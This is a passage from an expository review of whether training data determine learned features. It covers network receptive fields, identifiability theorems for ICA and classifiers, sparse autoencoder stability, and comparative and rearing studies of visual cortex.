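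Pruned networks also need a suitable task to develop local fields. Pellegrini and Biroli sorted the 1,000 ImageNet categories into ten groups in two ways, by meaning ("dog", "device") or arbitrarily. The photographs were the same, but local fields emerged only with the meaningful groups. With the arbitrary groups, the network mainly memorised its training images, and the connections that survived pruning looked random. In Chowers and Weiss's convolutional networks, by contrast, random labels hardly changed the energy profile, so they had little effect on which frequencies a layer favoured.

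When Pellegrini and Biroli used only a few per cent of the photographs, pruning no longer improved accuracy and the local fields disappeared. A theory by Ricci and colleagues may explain why so many photographs are needed. In artificial data with d inputs and a single non-Gaussian direction, any efficient algorithm needs on the order of d² examples to find that direction, and FastICA, the most popular version of ICA, needs about d⁴. A 7 × 7 colour patch has 147 inputs and a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072, so d² is more than 400 times as large for the whole image. A convolutional network needs many fewer photographs because its filters have few inputs and every photograph contains many patches.

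*Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) reports that a fully connected network learned sparse, local filters when trained with a penalty on its weights, but not when trained with ordinary gradient descent. Unlike sparse coding, which favours few active units, this kind of penalty favours few connections.

The other method changes only the input distribution. *Scaling MLPs* (2023) describes fully connected networks trained on ImageNet21k, a larger version of ImageNet. Their first-layer weights remained largely unstructured, even with so many photographs. When the training also used *data augmentation*, which adds altered copies of the photographs, such as crops and mirror images, the weights became local, and more so as the number of photographs increased. Because the learner is unchanged, this is the closest result to gradient descent learning local weights from photographs without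 pruning or a penalty. However, the only evidence is pictures of 25 units from each network.

### Localised fields without a preferred angle

The inverse participation ratio cannot distinguish an edge detector from a detector of bright spots. A unit with a weight of 1 on all sixteen pixels of a 4 × 4 patch responds to a bright square. If the weights in the left half are −1 instead, the unit responds to a vertical edge. The ratio is 1/16 for both units because it uses only the squares and fourth powers of the weights, which are the same for 1 and −1.

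Lufkin and colleagues report that their units were not selective for angle or phase. Ingrosso and Goldt's images contain sharp edges at every angle, so edges in the data are not enough for this kind of learner to develop oriented filters. Units may also become localised through a different process on artificial images than on photographs. In Ingrosso and Goldt's network, the excess kurtosis of the hidden units' inputs became negative as the receptive fields formed, while in Ricci and colleagues' convolutional networks it became positive.

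Excess kurtosis was also positive in the pruned networks of Redman and colleagues, who measured it on weighted sums of many pixels. Lufkin and colleagues' requirement of negative excess kurtosis applies to individual pixels. Redman and colleagues see a conflict between the two results, but they may be compatible, because the elliptical distributions show that such sums can have a very high kurtosis without any localisation.

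The table shows how much researchers had to add to gradient descent to obtain each property of an edge detector.

| Property | Images | What the learner had besides gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for middle frequencies | Photographs | Convolution, and labels that could be random |
| Localised fields | Artificial, with sharp edges | A task of telling two correlation lengths apart |
| Localised fields | Photographs with augmentation | Category labels |
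| Localised fields, some of them oriented | Photographs | Pruning and meaningful labels |
| Localised, oriented fields | Photographs | Convolution and labels, or an objective that favours sparse or independent outputs |

Networks have learned localised features without convolution, pruning or a preference for sparseness, but only when trained on a task. Oriented features have always appeared with at least one of those three aids. In convolutional classifiers, the architecture confines each filter to a small window but does not favour any striped pattern within it, so the stripes probably come from the photographs. Training such a classifier on Gaussian images with the same covariance as the photographs, as Redman and colleagues did with pruned networks, would test this directly.

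## Identifiability: when the data allow only one answer

Experiments can compare only the learners that someone has trained, and an untested learner might behave differently, but a theorem can cover a whole class of learners. The relevant theorems concern *identifiability*. A model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different data distributions, so that unlimited data would leave only one possible set of values.

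*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates identifiability with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses reveal it. But suppose a computer simulates each toss by drawing a hidden number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The probability of heads then depends only on μ/σ. It is the same for μ = 1 and σ = 2 as for μ = 2 and σ = 4, so no estimation method can tell the two apart from the tosses.

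For images, the hidden numbers are *factors* such as an object's position and size. A process g turns the factors z into an input x = g(z), and a learner turns x into activity f(x). The theorems state how closely f(x) must match z. They usually leave some freedom in how f(x) can differ from z, which corresponds to the allowed transformations in the definition of a feature fixed by the data. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of freedom, using the example of an electrical circuit whose factors are temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V.

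| Remaining freedom | Example of the learned units | What one unit represents |
|---|---|---|
| Order and scale | 2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V | One factor |
| Smooth distortion of each factor | tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V | One factor, on a warped scale |
| Any linear map | Four different weighted sums of T, R, I and V | Possibly a mixture of all four |

### Linear mixtures

If two people speak at once in a room with two microphones, each microphone records a different weighted sum of the two voices. Hyvärinen and Oja (1999) use this example to introduce independent component analysis (ICA). In general, the recordings are x = As, where s contains the sources and A is an unknown matrix of weights. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that x determines the sources up to order and scale if A is invertible, the sources are independent, and at most one source is Gaussian.

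The proof relies on Darmois and Skitovich's result from the 1950s that if two weighted sums of independent sources are themselves independent, every source that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. Suppose a learner finds as many independent outputs as there are sources. Each output is a weighted sum of the true sources, and no non-Gaussian source can appear in more than one output, so each output must be a single source, rescaled. If two sources were Gaussian, whitening would leave the rotation between them undetermined, but a single Gaussian source has no other to mix with.

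The theorem covers the earlier example of two Laplace sources. It does not guarantee that ICA will find edge filters in photographs, because photographs are not sums of independent sources.

### Nonlinear mixtures

Pixels are not weighted sums of an object's position and size, so most vision problems need a nonlinear version of the theorem. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that, without limits on how the sources can mix, infinitely many different sets of independent sources explain the same data, so the theorem has no general nonlinear version.

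Their construction works for any two variables, such as people's height x₁ and weight x₂. Replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height:

u = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

At every height, the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so u is independent of height, and together the two determine the original data. But weight and the percentile of height among people of the same weight are also independent and also determine the data, so independence gives no reason to prefer either description. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that any observed variable could count as an independent source. Requiring non-Gaussian sources doesn't help, since a smooth distortion can give a variable any distribution.

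Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a similar result for *disentangled* representations, in which each unit follows one factor. For any set of independent factors, they construct a mixed-up set with exactly the same distribution:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile.
2. Convert the percentiles to values of a standard Gaussian.
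3. Rotate the Gaussian values so that each new value depends on all the old ones.
4. Undo the second and first steps.

For example, let an object's position and size be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Position 0.9 and size 0.5 convert to the Gaussian values 1.28 and 0. Rotating this pair by 45° gives 0.91 and 0.91, which convert back to 0.82 and 0.82. If the object moves to position 0.5 without changing size, both new numbers fall to 0.5. A learner that sees only unlabelled images cannot tell whether position and size generated them or the two mixtures did.

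Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images with 50 random seeds per setting. The seed and the adjustable settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they could not pick out the well-disentangled models without knowing the true factors. They conclude that disentanglement requires a learner with built-in preferences that suit the data, not that it is impossible in practice.

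### Adding labels

Extra information about each input can restore identifiability. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, this information can be the time the input arrived or another observed variable, as long as the distributions of the sources change with it in a sufficiently varied way. Labels are an important case because with them the theory can extend to image classifiers and language models.

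Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider networks that assign each possible answer y the probability

p(y | x) = exp(w_y · f(x)) / Σ_y′ exp(w_y′ · f(x)),

where f(x) is the activity of the last layer before the answer and w_y is a learned vector for answer y. Most image classifiers have this form, and so do GPT-2 and GPT-3, for which x is the text so far and y is the next word or piece of a word. For any two answers a and b, the sum at the bottom cancels:

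log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = (w_a − w_b) · f(x).

If a second network, with f̃ and w̃, gives the same probabilities, then

(w_a − w_b) · f(x) = (w̃_a − w̃_b) · f̃(x).

Suppose both last layers have M dimensions. With at least M + 1 sufficiently varied answers, we can write M equations of this kind and solve them, which gives f̃(x) = A f(x) for a single invertible matrix A. The two representations are therefore the same up to a linear map, however different the networks' weights are. Real networks only approximate this, but in Roeder and colleagues' experiments the match became closer with more data, larger networks and longer training.

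This theorem compares one network with another, so both could represent the world in the same misleading way. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, compare a network with the true factors, which requires a model of where the data come from. In their model, the factors form a point z on a sphere, each class c has a centre v_c on the sphere, and examples of the class scatter around its centre with density

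p(z | c) ∝ exp(κ v_c · z),

where a larger κ means a tighter cluster. A process g then turns z into an image and never gives two different points the same image.

If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = κ(v_a − v_b) · z. The usual training objective, *cross-entropy*, penalises a classifier for giving the correct label a low probability. A classifier that reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy must output the true probabilities, so

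(w_a − w_b) · f(x) = κ(v_a − v_b) · z.

This is Roeder and colleagues' equation with the true factors in place of the second network, so f(x) must be a linear function of z. The labels need not mean anything to people. The result also holds if each training image has its own label, shared only with its altered copies. Two networks trained on different labels would then still agree up to a linear map, if the same factors and the same process g generated their images.

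### Do people meet the assumptions?

The theorem would explain why people and classifiers might represent the same factors if people also met its assumptions, but at least some of those assumptions clearly fail.

| Assumption | Human learning |
|---|---|
| Each input comes with a label from a large, varied set | Rarely true. Most of what people see has no label, though following one object from moment to moment might serve the same purpose |
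| All classes are equally tight, symmetrical clusters | Unlikely. Chairs vary more than tennis balls |
| Different factors always produce different inputs | False for a single view. A small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the retina |
| The representation has as many dimensions as there are factors | Unknown, since nobody has a complete list of the factors behind everyday scenes |
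| The learner has unlimited data and reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy | False for the data, and nobody knows whether the brain minimises anything like cross-entropy |

Real classifiers don't meet all of these conditions either, so it matters how quickly the result breaks down as conditions worsen. Reizinger and colleagues tested this on artificial data by predicting the true factors from the learned representation with a linear map. The map explained 99.8% of the variation with five factors, 97.2% with ten and 82.1% with twenty, but only 65.5% with five factors and much tighter clusters. The data satisfied the model in all these cases, so the lower scores came from finite data and imperfect training. Changing the clusters to a Gaussian shape did little harm (99.6%), but changing them to a Laplace shape did more (85.4%).

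The evidence from real photographs is weaker. Using the last layer of a trained classifier, Reizinger and colleagues could predict most of the properties that people had annotated in ImageNet photographs, such as differences in shape or texture, at better than chance. But they could also predict some, such as brightness, from raw pixels or untrained networks. They acknowledge that the annotated properties are probably not the factors that generated the photographs.

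### Information that the answers do not reveal

A network can also carry information that it never uses. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, splits a classifier into a representation h and a readout c, which turns the representation into an answer. We can add any other property q(x) of the input to the representation and have the readout ignore it:

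h′(x) = (h(x), q(x)), c′(u, v) = c(u).

A network's representation can change to include, say, the colour of the background while every answer stays the same. We can therefore infer a property of the representation from the network's answers only if every permitted combination of h and c that gives those answers has the property. Sevetlidis also trained networks on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, and found that different training constraints led to different representations at similar accuracy.

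This is consistent with Roeder and colleagues' theorem, which applies only when the answers depend on every dimension of the last layer. That condition can fail in ordinary classifiers. ResNet50, for example, has 2,048 dimensions in its last layer, but ImageNet has only 1,000 classes. The differences between 1,000 answer vectors span at most 999 dimensions, so at least 1,049 dimensions have no effect on the answers. The vision transformer that Reizinger and colleagues tested has 768 dimensions, few enough to meet the condition.

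### Reading out a feature and finding its direction

Even when the theorems apply, two networks' features can still differ by a linear map. Suppose that one network has a unit for size s and a unit for brightness b, while another has the units u₁ = s + b and u₂ = s − 2b. A weighted sum recovers size from the second network, because (2u₁ + u₂)/3 = s. Weighted sums can read the same quantities out of both networks. But neither unit in the second network represents size or brightness alone, and linear identifiability does not determine which directions of activity are the features, those for s and b or those for s + b and s − 2b.

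Common tests can hide this difference. One pairs each factor with a learned unit and averages the correlations. Joshi and colleagues applied it to artificial representations in which every unit was a mixture of factors, and scores reached 0.97 out of 1 when the true factors were correlated with each other. The score also rises with the number of units. By their formula, 10,000 random units tested on 100 inputs would score about 0.4. Another test gave a perfect score to a representation that had lost nine of ten factors. Predicting the factors with a linear map, as Reizinger and colleagues did, avoids several of these errors but cannot distinguish separate factors from mixtures.

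The list of true factors can also be ambiguous. In the circuit, temperature determines resistance, and voltage is current times resistance, so temperature and current alone determine all four quantities. Joshi and colleagues argue that the list of two and the list of four are both valid, and that the choice between them depends on the purpose.

### Sparse autoencoders that disagree

In the two-source example, a preference for sparse outputs was enough to select one rotation. *Sparse autoencoders* apply the same idea to the activity inside a trained network. An encoder turns the activity h into a longer list of mostly zero values z, and a decoder reconstructs h as a weighted sum of learned directions:

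z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where σ sets most of the values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the full set is the *dictionary*. The theory of sparse coding gives some reason for optimism. As *Position* (2025) explains, the data determine a dictionary up to order and scale if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations and their directions meet certain conditions.

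In practice, the features a sparse autoencoder learns depend heavily on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on activity from the same language model, changing only the random starting weights. They matched features across each pair and counted a match as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. The autoencoders shared 42% of their features on Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was larger. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others.

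Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to common words in legal and formal language, and its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Being easy to interpret is therefore poor evidence that a feature is the only correct one. Paulo and Belrose conclude that sparse autoencoders are a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a complete list of the features it uses.

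Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more optimistic account in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

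The unstable features also tended to lie in the same subspace from one seed to the next. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders find the same region of activity but divide it differently. They tested this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time. In GPT-2, however, the shared subspace has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so finding it again is much weaker evidence about individual features than finding the same direction would be.

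The measured stability also depends on the autoencoder. The main experiment used one that kept only the 64 largest values active for each input. An older type with a penalty on total activity had almost no unstable features at a similar sparseness, but reconstructed less of the variation in activity (83% compared with 89%). Even after training on ten billion words and word pieces, about 8% of features were still unstable. When Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, so the stability in the trained model reflects something it had learned.

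One source of disagreement is that sparse descriptions may not be unique even when the dictionary is fixed. For example, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in a plane, the point (2, 1) can be written as 2(1, 0) + (0, 1) or as (1, 0) + (1, 1), and both descriptions use two directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two equally accurate encoders can activate different features from the same dictionary. The descriptions become nearly unique if features that occur together have sufficiently distinct directions and the combinations vary enough. The paper also distinguishes agreement between runs from agreement with the true features, since runs can agree on the wrong features. If runs disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

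Autoencoders can also miss features because the encoder has to find the active ones in a single step. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaced the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input, much as Olshausen and Field had done for photographs. On artificial data with known features, a standard autoencoder recovered a dictionary of about 3,000 features almost perfectly but failed on a dictionary of about 12,000. Existing methods also did worse when some features were much rarer than others. The new method recovered nearly all the features in all 16 settings, so those data did determine the features, and the usual autoencoders had failed to find them.

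On real vision and language models, the new method improved agreement between seeds by 17.6% for the dictionaries and 35.9% for the activities, relative to the average of six kinds of autoencoder. These improvements are harder to interpret because nobody knows the true features. The method also penalises similar directions that are active together, and strengthening a built-in preference like this can make runs agree whether or not it suits the data. But on the artificial data, methods whose runs agreed more also tended to recover more of the true features.

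Some conclusions don't depend on which dictionary of features a sparse autoencoder learns. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to networks that solve physics equations. Matched features from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but the measured localisation of causal effects stayed stable even when the networks themselves were retrained.

Sparse autoencoders can reveal agreement between networks that looked different. A network with more features than units has to mix several features in each unit. If a unit in one network represents a single feature and a unit in another mixes three equally, their correlation is at most 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, even though both networks have the feature. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained small networks from different random starts and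 found that the networks mixed the same features differently. When the researchers compared autoencoder features instead of units, the networks with 16 or 32 units matched much better. Autoencoder features from image networks also predicted human brain responses better than the original units did.

### Inputs outside the training distribution

Roeder and colleagues' equation holds only for inputs that could occur in the training data. Suppose two networks' features, f and f̃, are related by f̃(x) = A f(x) + r(x), where r(x) is zero for every possible training input and large elsewhere. The networks then satisfy the theorem and give identical outputs on every possible training input, but their outputs can differ completely on a new kind of input.

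In Reizinger and colleagues' model, every class has some probability of producing any point on the sphere, so even a rare combination of the factors is inside the training distribution. But the theorem does not cover images that depend on a new factor or come from a different process g. For sparse autoencoders, Nelson and colleagues' guarantee requires distinct directions only for combinations of features that occur in the data. If two features with similar directions never occurred together in training but later do, an input may again have more than one sparse description.

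## Evidence from other species and from altered rearing

Brains do not meet all the assumptions of these theorems, and researchers cannot retrain an animal's brain from scratch with a different objective. But evolution has produced many visual systems that differ in their eyes, brains and needs while receiving light from the same world. If two distant lineages share a feature that their common ancestor lacked, each must have acquired it separately, and their similar surroundings are a possible cause. If species in the same surroundings have different features, the differences probably come from their bodies, brains or needs.

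The first test for a feature fixed by the data holds the data constant and varies the learner. Comparing species resembles this test, but the data are only roughly constant because animals in the same place can receive quite different images. Dyakova, Müller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Image statistics of the environment surrounding freely behaving hoverflies* that what is natural for an animal depends on its behaviour. Male hoverflies hover in shafts of sunlight between trees, surrounded by dense texture and intricate shadows, while a mouse under the same trees sees a different scene.

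### Motion detection in flies and people

Flies and people both use a higher-order statistic of natural scenes to judge motion, although their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and their visual systems have very different layouts.

The standard model of motion detection compares two neighbouring points at two moments. Let the contrast at a point be 1 if it is light and −1 if it is dark. Write c₁ and c₂ for the left and right points at the earlier moment, and c₁′ and c₂′ for the same points slightly later. The model calculates

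P = c₁c₂′ − c₂c₁′,

which is positive for motion to the right and negative for motion to the left. Suppose a light edge moves right, so that at first only the left point is light and later both are. Then P = (1)(1) − (−1)(1) = 2. For a dark edge moving right, P = (−1)(−1) − (1)(−1) = 2 as well, so P cannot distinguish light edges from dark ones. A product of three values can:

T = c₁c₁′c₂′ − c₂c₁′c₂′

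is 2 for the light edge and −2 for the dark one.

Three-point signals like T do not cancel out over a natural scene, because light edges can have much more contrast than dark ones. They would cancel if light and dark edges were mirror images of each other. In simulations that moved natural photographs past detectors with a fly's spacing and timing, adding a three-point signal to P raised the correlation between estimated and true velocity by about 40%. This signal combines two points at the earlier moment with one at the later moment. Adding T, which combines one earlier point with two later ones, made hardly any difference.

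Flickering black and white patterns can contain three-point correlations but, on average, no two-point ones, so a detector that compares only pairs of points should detect no motion in them. Yet fruit flies walking in place on a ball turned with these patterns, at up to about a fifth of the speed that two-point patterns produced. Swapping black and white made the flies turn the other way. People also see motion in these patterns. After they watched moving light edges, one of the patterns seemed to reverse direction, but watching moving dark edges did not have this effect.

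Chen, Mandel and colleagues (2019) report in *Asymmetric ON-OFF processing of visual motion* that experiments have found this sensitivity in animals from several phyla, the major branches of the animal kingdom. These lineages are so distantly related that they probably did not inherit it from a common ancestor, though nobody can test that ancestor. Natural scenes are a plausible cause because the sensitivity is useful only if light and dark differ as they do in those scenes. The circuits need not be alike across species. Fitzgerald and Clark (2015) show in *Nonlinear circuits for naturalistic visual motion estimation* that separate channels for light and dark can make motion estimates more accurate by exploiting this difference. The comparison across species suggests that they use the same statistic, but it cannot show what would happen if the scenes changed.

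### Orientation-selective cells and orientation maps

Cats, monkeys and mice all have many cells that prefer edges at one angle. All three are mammals with a primary visual cortex, so common ancestry could explain this similarity. It could also explain why rats and people have similar sensitivity to textures. Differences in where the selectivity arises are slightly better evidence for an environmental cause, because a feature that species compute at different stages is less likely to be a by-product of one inherited circuit. In cats, most highly selective cells are in the cortex, but Pettigrew (1974), in *Line Detectors, Lion Detectors, and the Critical Period*, notes that rabbits have many of them in the eye.

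The arrangement of these cells also differs between species. In cats and monkeys, neighbouring cells prefer similar angles, and the preferred angle changes smoothly across the cortex except at scattered points called pinwheels, where all angles meet. This arrangement is called an *orientation map*. Mice, rats and squirrels have no such map, and cells with different preferences are mixed together.

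In *Pooling strategies in V1 can account for the functional and structural diversity across species*, Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues (2022) reproduced both arrangements by changing one part of a model. The model's first layer learns a sparse code for natural images, and its second layer learns a sparse code for a summary of the first layer's activity. Feedback from the second layer adjusts the first. The summary keeps only the largest response in each small group of first-layer units. If four units respond with 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the second layer receives the 0.9 but no information about which unit produced it.

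The groups can contain either the same filter at neighbouring positions in the image or different filters that are neighbours on a grid. The choice affects both the map and the number of *complex cells*. These cells prefer one angle but, unlike simple cells, respond almost regardless of the exact position of the light and dark stripes.

| Units grouped by | Orientation map in the first layer | Complex cells in the second layer |
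|---|---|---|
| Position in the image | No | Up to 60% |
| Place on the grid of filters | Yes | Almost none |
| Both | Yes | Up to 100% |

Boutin and colleagues suggest that a map forms because it keeps the second layer's errors small. If neighbouring filters prefer similar angles, losing track of which one responded causes less error. The map disappeared when they removed the feedback.

Every version of the model learned edge-like filters from the same photographs. So in this model, the images and the preference for sparseness produce the edge detectors, and the architecture determines their arrangement. An orientation map fails the first test even if the selectivity of individual cells passes it.

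The model does not show that cats and mice really differ in this way. It predicts that animals without maps should have fewer complex cells, which is true of mice. But squirrels, which also lack maps and rely heavily on vision, have about as many complex cells as mammals with maps. The arrangement of cells can also differ within a species. Pettigrew showed kittens lines at one angle in one eye and at a different angle in the other, and sometimes found that cells had grouped by eye in one kitten and by angle in another of about the same age. The images alone therefore did not determine the arrangement.

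Some differences between species' features start with their sense organs. Bosch and colleagues, who argue that a system's representations depend on its own sensors, needs and surroundings, mention that mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor while people have three. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not red, and migratory birds detect the Earth's magnetic field. These cases rule out the claim that one environment gives every animal the same features. They are weaker evidence against the claim that data determine features, because p(x) covers only the inputs that reach a system. People don't see the ultraviolet patterns, so a bee and a person in the same meadow learn from different data. A fairer test would compare species with similar sensors and similar surroundings.

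### Kittens that saw only stripes

Rearing experiments can apply the second test because they change the images animals see while keeping the species the same. In an early example, Hirsch and Spinelli raised kittens that saw vertical stripes with one eye and horizontal stripes with the other. Blakemore and Cooper (1970) report in *Development of the Brain depends on the Visual Environment* that all 21 neurons with elongated receptive fields responded to only one eye, and that the orientation of all but one closely matched the stripes that eye had seen.

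Blakemore and Cooper raised kittens inside cylinders painted with stripes at a single angle. Pettigrew writes that later, in an ordinary room, a kitten that had seen vertical stripes would follow and play with an upright stick but ignore a horizontal one, while a kitten that had seen horizontal stripes did the opposite. Neither kitten had cells that responded selectively to the angle it had not seen.

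Other laboratories could not always repeat this. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013) report in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* that the early results ranged from no cells preferring the unseen angle to no effect on the distribution of preferred angles. The null result came from Stryker and Sherk (1975), in *Modification of cortical orientation selectivity in the cat by restricted visual experience*. Electrodes sample few cells, and an experimenter who knows which stripes a kitten saw might favour cells that match.

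In *Physiological consequences for the cat's visual cortex of effectively restricting early visual experience* (1978), nine cats had worn goggles with horizontal or vertical lines inside. The experimenters guarded against both problems by recording at regular intervals along the electrode's path, using a computer to help find each cell's preferred angle, and working without knowing which lines each cat had seen. Far fewer cells than normal were selective for any angle, but the selective cells tended to prefer the angle of the lines the cat had seen.

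This result fits two explanations. Experience may only *maintain* the selectivity of cells the kitten already has, so that cells for unseen angles lose theirs. Or it may *instruct* cells, changing their preferred angle. If experience only maintains selectivity, the images determine which features survive, but the features originally came from another source.

Optical imaging can help distinguish these explanations because it maps preferred angles over a large area of cortex. If experience only maintained cells, the area devoted to the angle the kitten saw should not grow. Hunt and colleagues report that this area grew by about 60% in kittens raised in striped surroundings, although cells that preferred unseen angles still occupied much of the cortex.

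Goggles with lenses that blur every angle except one had stronger effects. In *A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex*, Tanaka, Tani and colleagues (2009) kept these on kittens continuously for two weeks. In kittens that saw vertical and started wearing the goggles 27 to 29 days after birth, nearly the whole imaged area came to prefer vertical. When the treatment started after about 50 days of age, it no longer enlarged the area that preferred the angle the kitten saw, and sometimes shrank it slightly. Differences in age and hours of exposure may explain some of the earlier disagreement.

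Tanaka and colleagues also imaged one kitten before and after a week of seeing only vertical orientations. Responses to vertical grew, and responses to horizontal fell by at least as much. The effect was often temporary. In four kittens that began wearing goggles between days 29 and 39, three days of normal vision removed it completely. *Development and Reorganization of Orientation Representation in the Cat Visual Cortex* reports that a kitten wearing goggles with flat lenses developed a normal orientation map, so the goggles themselves did not cause the effect.

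The number of cells that respond best to each angle therefore passes the second test in cats. It also passes in young rats, which have no orientation map. In rabbits, however, Pettigrew reports that rearing with a single angle had no effect on cortical preferences, presumably because the connections in the rabbit's eye form before the animal sees anything.

All these kittens still saw edges. Pettigrew and colleagues tested whether kittens need to see edges to keep their edge detectors by raising them in a black sphere with tiny holes in its roof, where they saw only points of light. Many of their cells responded to a small spot anywhere in a large part of the visual field, and stopped responding when the spot grew beyond about half a degree. None gave the usual strong, selective response to lines. Olshausen and Field's sparse-coding algorithm similarly learned single pixels instead of edges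 from images of scattered pixels, though each of its units responded at only one position.

Hunt and colleagues tested whether sparse coding predicts the effects of different kinds of unusual rearing. They trained three models that favour sparse or independent outputs on pairs of images, one for each eye, and altered the images to imitate six conditions, including stripes, a covered eye and eyes that point in different directions. In every condition, all three models changed in the same direction as cats raised that way. With stripes, for example, more units preferred the stripes' angle and more responded to both eyes. Because the three models agree, the result depends less on one algorithm, but it does not rule out other kinds of learning rules.

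They also proposed a harder test, raising animals with visual noise that is sparser than natural scenes. Their models predict that these animals would develop small, highly localised receptive fields very unlike those of normal simple cells, even if they also saw some natural scenes.

### Visual input to the auditory cortex

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, studied ferrets in which surgery had caused the auditory cortex to receive signals from the eye instead of the ear. The auditory cortex developed an orientation map, in which cells with similar preferred angles are grouped together, as in the visual cortex. Such a map therefore does not require tissue already specialised for vision.

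The match was imperfect. Sur told MIT News that the rewired cortex had "less graceful organization" than the visual cortex, so the tissue made some difference. The experiment also varies the learner only a little, because both areas are cortex in the same animal, share many cell types and learning rules, and receive signals that have already passed through the same retina. It shows that two areas of ferret cortex respond similarly to visual input, but not that any learner would.

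Another experiment showed that the ferrets could use the rewired area to tell light from sound and lost this ability when the experimenters destroyed the area. *Against cortical reorganisation* objects that detecting a light does not require orientation selectivity. The ferrets may have had orientation-selective cells without using them to judge angles.

### Selectivity before visual experience

The strongest objection to an explanation based on images is that young animals have orientation-selective cells before they have seen anything. Sherk and colleagues (1976) found such cells in visually inexperienced kittens, already arranged so that nearby columns preferred similar angles. The cells responded more weakly and erratically than those of adult cats, but Sherk and colleagues concluded that orientation selectivity is innate. Pettigrew thought that such kittens had only slight preferences,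 which experience then shaped. But even slight preferences that exist before the eyes open cannot have been created by images seen during the animal's lifetime.

One reply is that natural selection had already fitted the brains of the kittens' ancestors to images. This is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can change the scenes those ancestors saw.

Another reply is that the brain learns before birth or eye opening from activity that it generates itself. In a young retina, bursts of firing called *retinal waves* spread from cell to cell. *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* describes three stages of these waves in mice. The first stage starts before birth, and waves occur about once a minute during the second.

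Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008), in *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*, tested whether spontaneous activity could teach a learner to detect edges. They marked a random fraction p of the points on a grid as able to fire and activated a small cluster. Any other marked point fired if at least t points within a radius of three were already active, and the activity spread until no more points could fire. This produced irregular patches with sharp borders.

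Independent component analysis (ICA) of 10,000 small pieces of these patterns produced localised, oriented filters much like those it learns from photographs. Images from a more realistic simulation of retinal waves gave similar filters. Random patterns with pairwise correlations like those of photographs, but no higher-order structure, did not. Waves and photographs therefore share the statistics that lead ICA to these filters, presumably because both contain sharp boundaries. *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells* used a different objective, favouring outputs that change slowly, and obtained complex cells.

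Albert and colleagues showed that one learning method could work both before and after an animal's eyes open, but they did not show that the brain works this way. Their patterns are also more abstract than real waves. The researchers mostly chose p so that the patches looked alike at every scale, which is not true of known retinal waves.

The waves come from the animal's own body, so they count as part of the learner unless natural scenes somehow shaped them. Any activity that spreads between neighbouring cells has a front, whatever the animal's ancestors saw. If such a front is all that waves and photographs have in common, a brain could acquire edge detectors from its waves in a world without edges. We can therefore credit the environment for edge detectors learned from waves only if natural selection fitted the waves, or the way the brain learns from them, to natural scenes.

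### Does the pattern of the waves matter?

Some selectivity does depend on spontaneous activity. In ferrets, a drug that silences the cortex prevents orientation selectivity from developing, even though orientation maps don't seem to require visual experience. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity on the development of direction selectivity* reports that mice without normal waves of spontaneous activity in their first week almost completely lacked retinal selectivity for horizontal motion, while mice without visual experience developed it normally. Neither result shows that the cells learned from the pattern of the activity, because activity with any pattern might have been enough for growth.

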